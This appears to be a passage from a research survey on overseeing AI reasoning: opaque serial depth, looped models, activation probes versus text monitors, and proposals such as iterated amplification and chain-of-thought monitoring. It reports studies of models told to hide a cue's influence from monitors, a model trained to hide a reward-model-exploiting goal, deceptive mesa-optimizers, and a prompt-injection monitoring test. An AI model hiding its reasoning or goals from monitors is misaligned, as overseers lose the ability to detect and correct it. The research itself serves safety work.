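The figures work out to 173 to 188 operations per layer, so within one model family the layer count is a good guide to the total. They are upper bounds, because nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network. Text length has very little effect on the total. For the largest model the formula is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text with filler adds 20 operations.

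The researchers also released a program that takes seconds to compute a bound on depth, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers suggest that such models probably have lower depth in general, but the comparison is weak because the model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the program gives a higher bound for the 26B mixture-of-experts model (21,235) than for the conventional 31B model (13,750).

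### A model that revises its text in parallel

Every count depends on which points a person can read, and DiffusionGemma shows how much. This Google DeepMind model does not write from left to right. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, with one forward pass for each revision. Between passes it keeps the current draft and, for each position i, a blend of the candidate tokens:

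`s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) · e(v)`

Here p_i(v) is the probability that token v belongs at position i, and e(v) is the list of numbers that represents v inside the network. A person can read the draft but not the blend.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the depth under both assumptions. If the states between passes are unreadable, the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model with the same underlying network. It falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure, if the states are readable. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces the figure to about a third.

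To test whether the blends are readable, the team first kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it needs only a short list of tokens at each position for those tasks. The team then examined these tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% were the same as, or similar to, the final token at that position or a neighboring one. Most of what passes between revisions therefore seems to be guesses at the final text. A looser filter that kept the eight most likely tokens let through many unrelated ones, and the team can't rule out that some of them contribute to hidden reasoning.

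DiffusionGemma also scored about as well as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's monitorability tests. This is weaker evidence, because its answers in those tests ran over many blocks, and the model finishes one block before it starts the next. The team also had to leave out several tests, including the only available test for misbehavior, in which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

Readable drafts do not always explain how the model got from one draft to the next. In one task, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first favored 9, but a few revisions later it had filled in the reasoning further down and changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers and then replaced it. The 3 is missing from the final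 text, so a monitor would need the drafts to follow the calculation. With 48 revisions of 256 positions each, the monitor would have up to 12,288 positions to read for each block.

### A rule that applies before training

Engels and colleagues could run these tests only because the model already existed. A developer choosing a design needs an answer earlier, and two experts might disagree about whether a given state is readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the judgment with a rule about where a token comes from. Their measure counts a point as a break in the hidden path if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three conditions:

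- Training on human-understandable material, such as text, code or images, first taught the model to produce outputs at that point.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, which excludes activations, blends and invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

DiffusionGemma has high depth by this rule because a blend of tokens does not count as a token. Diffusion models that pass on only a draft have low depth. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge the tests on DiffusionGemma but doubt that such methods will keep working as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that a lot of reinforcement learning could make a future model's states much less readable. The tests are better evidence than the rule for the released model, but only the rule can be applied to a model that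 nobody has trained yet.

Under this rule, a model's depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into gibberish. The researchers chose this deliberately, since a developer can't predict from a model's design whether its reasoning will become garbled, but a low depth doesn't guarantee readable text.

For an ordinary transformer, they give the approximation

`depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)`

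where L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per token in each layer, S the text length, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the 60-layer model has d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 5,160. Four loops bring it to 20,640 and 100 latent steps to 516,000. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. These figures are on a different scale from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because a single operation can do more. Gemma 3 1B comes to 1,954 here, compared with 4,490.

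Depth in open-weight models has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if this trend and past growth in training computation continue, depth will rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers can also double depth immediately by running the same layers twice.

### More loops in the same model

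If extra depth lets a model hide more, adding loops should make its reasoning harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested this in October 2026 with two small Ouro models, which normally run four loops. The larger has 48 layers, so going from four loops to eight raises its depth from 192 layers to 384. The researchers gave the models eight kinds of task with a helpful cue in the prompt, such as the right answer presented as the user's guess. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide the cue's influence. Another language model served as the monitor. The score compares how often the monitor noticed the cue's influence with the minimum share of answers the cue must have caused.

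On three of the eight tasks, the scores fell as loops were added in the stress tests. These are the results for the smaller model when the prompt told it directly not to mention the cue:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither the models' accuracy nor the length of their reasoning explained the changes. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops wrote that it was aiming for the user's guess. With six loops it used the guess only as a check, and with eight it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess. However, eight loops is twice the usual setting, and running a model outside its usual setting could change how it writes for other reasons.

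In the second comparison, looping itself did not appear to make a model harder to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, giving it an effective depth of 44. The researchers compared it with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. When told to conceal the cue, it averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. These models also differ in training data and ability, which could hide a moderate effect. Both results would make sense if loops matter because they add depth, since a looped model should then be no harder to monitor than an equally deep ordinary model.

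### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth (looping). According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

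Jakub Pachocki made the most specific statement, writing that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so this does not give an absolute figure. The statement would also be true of a model with no loops and a larger number of ordinary layers. One guess, in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, is that Astra has three or four loops through a network somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

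Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider the evidence consistent with depth being a significant reason Astra is harder to monitor. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less on written reasoning. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning. The last reason is hard to separate from depth, because extra depth should also improve unwritten reasoning. Testing Astra with different numbers of loops would help, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

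Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. A developer can train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later, which isn't possible with ordinary layers. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with 32 loops on average and can run 64. But later models have used fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved their model too little to justify the extra computation.

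Looping also reduces computation less than some reports suggest. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But Raschka explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers, and that the main benefit is not having to store a second set of weights in memory. In a comparison that matched computation per token, total parameters and memory for saved activations, looping reduced the training computation needed by an estimated 6.8% to 18%.

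Looped models normally store separate activations for each loop. Sharing them across loops would use less memory but hide much more computation. The last loop at one token could pass its results to the first loop at the next token without going through the text, so the hidden path would grow with every token. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing and rejected it because the model got worse.

### What a bound on depth leaves open

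Opaque serial depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them down, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps, the network's depth stayed at 12 layers, but it learned to do more of the work inside those layers. Depth also doesn't show what the hidden steps are for, since a model can use the same layers to compute a product or to decide to ignore an instruction.

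Some of the counted steps may be trivial. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep under Sheffield and colleagues' rule for measuring depth, mainly because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long routine that rescales a table of 16 numbers. The routine adds 12,200 operations but contains nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

Conversely, a shallow network can do a lot if it works in parallel. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can determine whether two points in a graph are connected by a path of links if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard assumptions, a fixed depth is not enough. One method is to join known stretches of path in pairs, which doubles their length each round. If the network is wide enough, ten rounds cover a path of 1,024 links and twenty cover about a million,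 so on a problem like this, doubling the depth far more than doubles what a model can do without written reasoning.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving reports that experts on circuit complexity told him a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. Tests of unwritten reasoning also suggest that small increases in depth matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, in open-weight models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubled time horizon without chain of thought. That estimate had several confounders, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

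## Reading unwritten reasoning from a model's activations

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to learn what it worked out between written tokens. They can trace how the model computed one output, which takes hours of human work, or they can train a probe to detect one chosen fact. Once trained, the probe runs automatically.

### Tracing an answer step by step

An attribution graph shows which features led to an output and how strongly each one influenced the others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

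Researchers first trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, similar to the substitutes that Lin and colleagues built for a chess network. The replacement has 30 million features, which the researchers labeled by looking at the texts that activate them. For each prompt, they ran the replacement with Claude's own attention patterns and added "error nodes" for whatever it didn't reproduce. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the weak contributions and grouped features with related meanings.

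The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or add features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a memorized shortcut operated alongside the two-step inference.

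### A planned rhyme and a sum

In another test, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

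Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Claude write a line ending in "habit", while the same kind of edit at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it, including "like". In a sample of 25 poems, the team added features for a chosen word, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned word.

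The text gives no sign of this plan until the line is nearly finished. As in the chess and Sokoban networks, the plan affects the output, but here the researchers could not use a board to work out where to look for it.

Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

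Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it couldn't have used the explanation to reach the answer. But the team found similar mismatches in the chain of thought Claude wrote before answering other questions. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that led to that answer.

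### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of the computation. It treats Claude's attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show why information moved from one word to another. In a prompt about the opposite of "small", an important step seems to have happened in the computation of those attention patterns.

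Interpreting a graph takes a few hours even when the prompt is only tens of words long, and a reasoning model may write thousands. The researchers also say that finding nothing suspicious in a graph should lower an overseer's concern only very modestly, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

Finding something suspicious is more informative. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in reward models, and the model was reluctant to admit this goal when asked. The researchers found that features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Most of the support for "chocolate" did not come through the bias features, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

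### Answers settled before the text is finished

Probes are easier to apply to long reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used them to find out when a model's answer becomes predictable. They tried to predict the final answer from partial chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways: training a probe on the activations, making the model answer immediately, and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and report any answer it indicated.

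The probe gives each option k a score:

`score_k = Σ_i w_i (v_k · h_i)`, where `w_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)`

Here h_i is the activations at token i, and q and v_k are vectors learned in training. The weights w_i let the probe rely more on the tokens that matter most. Simple probes that read a single token did little better than guessing.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning. The text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

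On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe and the text monitor improved during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so GPT-OSS's text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too.

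Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early, once the probe reached 95% confidence, preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. A developer might do this to cut costs, but it would also leave a text monitor with less reasoning to check.

A February 2026 paper, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, seems to contradict this. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained probes on 12 tasks and found little sign of a global plan early in the reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a model trained on these tasks, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 when one digit remained to be counted, and 0.97 after the last one. All the digits were in the prompt, so a model that could count them silently would have had the answer from the start.

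On knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues did find an early signal, but they interpret it as a vague impression because the answers it pointed to were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning. On most tasks, probes also failed to predict how long the reasoning would be. They did well on the counting task only because a longer sequence takes longer to count.

Both studies found that answers are readable early when the model can recall them and late when it has to work through several steps. They disagree about whether an early readable answer is a settled decision. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so they probably settle more answers early, but neither study tested them.

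### A readable answer may be only the next word

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that finds "Paris" in them may therefore have found the next word rather than the model's conclusion. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate before reaching the right one.

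One probe predicted the next candidate the model would mention, and a separate probe predicted its final answer. Just before the model mentioned its first wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. At the same point, the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to its guessing rate of 18.6%. When the model reached its conclusion, the final answer was still unreadable 16 tokens before the model wrote it, but a probe could read it 86% of the time one token before.

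This is unlikely to explain the early answers on MMLU, since Boppana's probes could read them long before the text indicated a conclusion. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU and found that the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. The model, the task and the type of probe all changed, so they can't say what reversed the result.

Readings taken late in a model's reasoning are more doubtful. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed for a model's decision at several points in its reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a reader of the text alone. It scored 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations could contain what the model had just written.

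Reading information from a model's activations, even early, doesn't show that the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the model used the information about the rhyme. Han and colleagues also tried an intervention, but it failed its own checks.

### Activation monitors compared with text monitors

The newest direct comparison is from the AI developer Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect when someone was using the company's Beam model for harmful hacking. They compared the probe with three language models that read the text, using 6,282 sessions. They divided each session into chunks containing one request, action or explanation. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

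| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

The probe caught more harmful chunks than GLM-5.3 Flash but also flagged more harmless ones. A stricter setting makes the comparison fairer, because both then flagged about 1.6% of harmless chunks. At that setting, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and GLM caught 36.8%.

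For whole sessions, the probe led Kimi K3 by only 1.5 percentage points at the 5% setting. Its main advantage is therefore in locating the harm within a session, which matters if the operator wants to intervene before the model finishes helping. In about two-thirds of harmful sessions, the probe's first alarm came during or before the first harmful chunk.

The probe had an important advantage over the text monitors because it was trained on more than a million labeled chunks, while they had only instructions and made one judgment per chunk. The labels came from a slower language-model judge that read the text and worked through a series of policy questions. The probe is therefore a distilled version of a text monitor, and its score measures how often it agrees with the judge. The experiment shows that a probe can detect harm quickly and accurately, but not that it can find reasoning the text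 leaves out.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. This probe has about 350,000 parameters. With 64 users at once, it reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, or by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the most uncertain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, although the improvement was within the test's margin of error.

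### Unfamiliar cases and false alarms

Text monitors did better than the probe on some unfamiliar material. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe mostly on long sessions, then tested it on single requests about hacking. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.93%. When the researchers compared the monitors across all thresholds with less than 10% false alarms, all three text monitors beat the probe.

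The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with at most 0.09% for the text monitors. The probe checked every token, so it had many more chances to raise an alarm than the text monitors, which judged each session as a whole.

Probes can also fail when only the length of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They developed designs that handled long prompts, but these still did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

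*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows why a good overall score can be misleading. An AI agent read a tool's output that contained a planted instruction, and a monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One probe scored 0.92 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. The overall score averages across all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

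Gao set thresholds on calibration data to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, but in the test the rate was 18.7% for the main probe and 20% for a monitor that used only visible text. The test also had only 38 positive cases, slightly fewer than the planned minimum of 40.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

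`1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40`

An agent that takes hundreds of steps needs a much stricter threshold, at which the monitor will miss more real misuse.

### What a probe can add

Activations don't contain information beyond what the model has read, because the network computes them from that text. Gao expresses this as

`I(Y; A | O) = 0`

where Y is the behavior to predict, A the activations and O everything the model has read. Once a monitor knows O, learning A as well can't in principle improve its prediction. But that monitor would need a copy of the network and enough computing power to run it. In practice, a probe benefits from work that the model has already done. If a model silently multiplies 12 by 34, a probe might read 408 from its activations without being able to multiply.

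The main argument for using probes to supplement reading the text is that they take little compute and don't depend on what the model writes. A better text monitor helps little when the text leaves out relevant information. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the two g-mean² scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In a task where the model's reasoning seldom mentioned the bias behind its judgments, the stronger monitor caught no more misbehavior. A probe might still detect the hint's influence in the 11.8% of cases where Young found no mention of the hint in either the reasoning or the answer, but nobody has tested this.

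Someone still has to decide what the probe should look for. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that successful deception probes rely on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that had come to treat a harmful aim as right would have no such conflict, so a deception probe could miss it.

A probe usually needs labeled examples too. Alfano's probe was still improving at a million chunks, although *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that far fewer can be enough. For a simple concept, an overseer may not need a labeled dataset. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a probe made by recording a model's activations after the name "Sally Ride" and subtracting its activations for random words. When the model reasoned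 in an encoded form that people couldn't read directly, such probes responded most strongly near where it mentioned the concept.

By contrast, an attribution graph can reveal a step that nobody had thought to look for, such as the parallel routes in the sum. Lindsey and colleagues expect that forming the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. A researcher could use a graph to find a suspicious step and then train a probe to check for it in every conversation. But each probe works only for the model and the behavior it was trained on. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that tried to evade it, especially if developers had used the probe's scores in training.

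## Proposals for overseeing the slow process and the fast one

A probe or a text monitor can stop working when further training changes the model it monitors. Most proposals therefore cover how developers design and train a system as well as how they inspect the result. In some, people approve a slow process and then train a fast one to copy it. Others favor one kind of optimizer over the other, or try to keep a language model's reasoning in text for as long as possible.

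### Approving a slow process before compressing it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Suppose a person, H, has to decide whether the plans for a large bridge are safe. H can't check everything, but can split the question into smaller ones, give each to a copy of an AI assistant, X, and combine the answers. This is the amplification step, because H and the copies together can answer harder questions than H or X alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give the group's answers directly:

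`X_{n+1} = argmin_X E_q[ loss( X(q), Amp(H, X_n)(q) ) ]`

Here q is a question, and Amp(H, X_n)(q) is the answer that H reaches with copies of the current assistant. H then works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification as closely related to expert iteration, the loop of search and imitation that AlphaZero also uses. The main difference is that iterated amplification has no external reward to check the group's answers. AlphaZero's network learns partly from who won each game, so the results can correct a search that favors bad moves.

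An overseer can inspect which questions H asked, what the assistants answered and how H combined the answers. The method assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones, and that each new assistant preserves what H approved. The 2018 experiments support the first assumption only in simple cases. Networks learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, without receiving correct answers to the full problems, but a program that already knew how to split each task replaced the person.

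Small errors can build up over the rounds. Suppose an assistant answers simple questions correctly 99% of the time, and H needs ten such answers for each harder question. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the result wrong, H is right 0.99^10 ≈ 90% of the time. If the next assistant copies H exactly and H needs ten of its answers at the next level, H's accuracy falls to 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. Christiano suggested asking several copies and comparing their answers. A majority vote among three would raise accuracy from 90% to about 97% if their errors were independent. But copies of one network often share errors. During the cyclic attack, KataGo's search gathered thousands of evaluations that agreed with each other and were wrong.

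The second assumption is even weaker, because the distillation loss compares only answers. Two assistants that give the same answers in training get the same loss, even if one reached its answers in a way H would have rejected. Compression can also lose behavior that the slow process had. In the Gomoku experiment by Li and colleagues, the networks kept only a small part of the tactical module's behavior.

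Christiano's answer was to have the amplified group supervise its successor's training more closely. The group would examine the successor's internals and look for inputs that make it behave badly. The method would therefore depend on tools for reading activations and couldn't replace them.

### Rewarding steps as well as answers

In process supervision, people check each step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision checks only the final answer. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 34 and writes 12 × 4 = 58, 12 × 30 = 350 and 58 + 350 = 408. The two mistakes cancel out, so outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision penalizes the first two steps.

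Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Both led to about the same share of right answers on grade-school problems. But to get sound reasoning, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that had the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

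Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in harder mathematics. They trained a reward model to estimate whether each step was correct and scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimates:

`score = Π_i P(step i is correct)`

For each problem, they generated 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when a reward model trained only on final answers chose the solution. The team used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the result doesn't show how a model's reasoning changes when its steps are rewarded.

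Process supervision depends on graders being able to recognize a good step and on the steps they read being the ones that matter. The first condition is easier to meet in mathematics, but the second is doubtful even there, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that readers could hardly identify the steps that contributed to a right answer. If a developer later trains the model to work without written steps, the model may replace the approved steps with a different calculation.

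Process supervision can also conflict with monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that process supervision might make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. But process supervision might also make the written reasoning a less faithful account of the decision, because the model learns to write what graders reward. One compromise is to grade a worked solution that the model submits as part of its answer and leave the chain of thought before it ungraded. Experiments on training with output monitors suggest that grading only the output can still affect the chain of thought.

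### The safety case for amortized systems

Beren Millidge's argument concerns the kind of optimizer developers build. An explicit search with enough computing power can produce behavior unlike anything the system has done before. If the van program's objective doesn't mention private roads, for example, a longer search may find a shortcut through someone's farm. The overseer controls the search mainly through the objective, so any mistake in the objective matters a great deal.

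An amortized system depends on how its training carries over to new cases. Millidge argued that if the training data make harmful actions very unlikely, more computation and better algorithms should make the system match the data more closely and therefore make it safer. On this view, developers can control a system through its dataset as well as its reward. The main remaining risk is that the system generalizes badly. Millidge also expected steadily diminishing returns from more data and computation, which would make sudden jumps in ability less likely.

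One reader objected that almost any behavior can be described as modeling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make a system benign. In reinforcement learning, some of the data also come from the system's own attempts, so it can discover and repeat actions that developers didn't choose, even though they chose the reward.

KataGo shows another limit of the argument, because staying close to the training data did not protect its network from an opponent who chose the situations it faced. Without search, the network lost every game to the cyclic attack. Search lowered the attacker's win rate, so in this case the hybrid was safer than the amortized policy alone. But these losses were failures of competence, so they aren't evidence of which kind of system is more likely to pursue a harmful aim.

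Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce an optimizer inside a network. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training can produce such a system because a compact search procedure may handle varied tasks better than a large collection of learned responses. They call the result a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective if both lead to similar behavior during training. A mesa-optimizer that understood the training process might behave well to avoid being changed.

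Millidge accepted this possibility but thought that current networks made powerful internal search difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no built-in way to branch. Another reader replied that nobody knows what such a search requires. Later evidence partly supports this reply, since both Leela's network and the Sokoban agent can work on competing lines or routes at once. But neither system clearly meets Hubinger's definition, because researchers have not found an explicit objective that scores the options.

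Millidge pointed out that a language model could run a search across several forward passes, using written tokens to carry information between them. A chain of thought makes this easy, and looped designs add recurrence inside each pass. A developer therefore can't get the safety properties of an amortized system just by choosing a neural network over a search program, and someone still has to examine what the network learned to do.

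### Replacing the goal of an internal search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022) treats a network's internal search as an opportunity. A general-purpose search can work on many problems, so it needs an internal representation of its current goal. Wentworth proposes that researchers find this representation and replace it with the network's own concept of the goal the developers want, such as a person's intentions. They would not have to define human values completely, because the network would already have learned a usable concept.

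For this to work, the network must contain a search that accepts different goals, the current goal must be separable from the rest of the computation, and the network must have a suitable concept to replace that goal. Interpretability tools must also be good enough to find the goal and the concept. The van program is easy to retarget because its goal is a line of code. Even AlphaZero is harder, since its value network has learned to estimate who will win, and developers would generally have to train a new one to make it pursue another goal.

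The Sokoban agent is the best-understood test case, and it fits the proposal poorly. Researchers could redirect a box by editing the agent's plan, but they found no separate objective to replace, so changing one route is much easier than changing what the agent aims for.

Claude's planned rhymes are a slightly closer example. Lindsey and colleagues could usually change the word that ended a line, so the planned word acted as a replaceable target. But it was a target for only one line of verse, which doesn't show that a model represents its broader aims in a similar form.

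Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest that even if researchers identified and retargeted the network's look-ahead, later layers could still override it. Researchers would also have to check that the search controls the action.

### Keeping the reasoning in readable text

The proposals for written reasoning rely less on interpretability, because current models already put much of their reasoning in text. They depend on this text remaining useful to monitors long enough to be worth protecting.

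*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers use monitorability scores when they decide whether to train or deploy a model. If the scores fall during training, a developer could go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If a new architecture has no readable reasoning, the developer could decide whether to proceed and explain the decision when releasing the model. The paper says a small loss of monitorability might be worthwhile if process supervision greatly improved a model's behavior.

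In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also recommends making monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much the reasoning improves the monitors' performance. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

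Publishing the reasoning itself is more controversial. Users could report problems they see in it, but a company might then feel pressure to train its models to write reasoning that looks respectable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore makes no recommendation for or against it.

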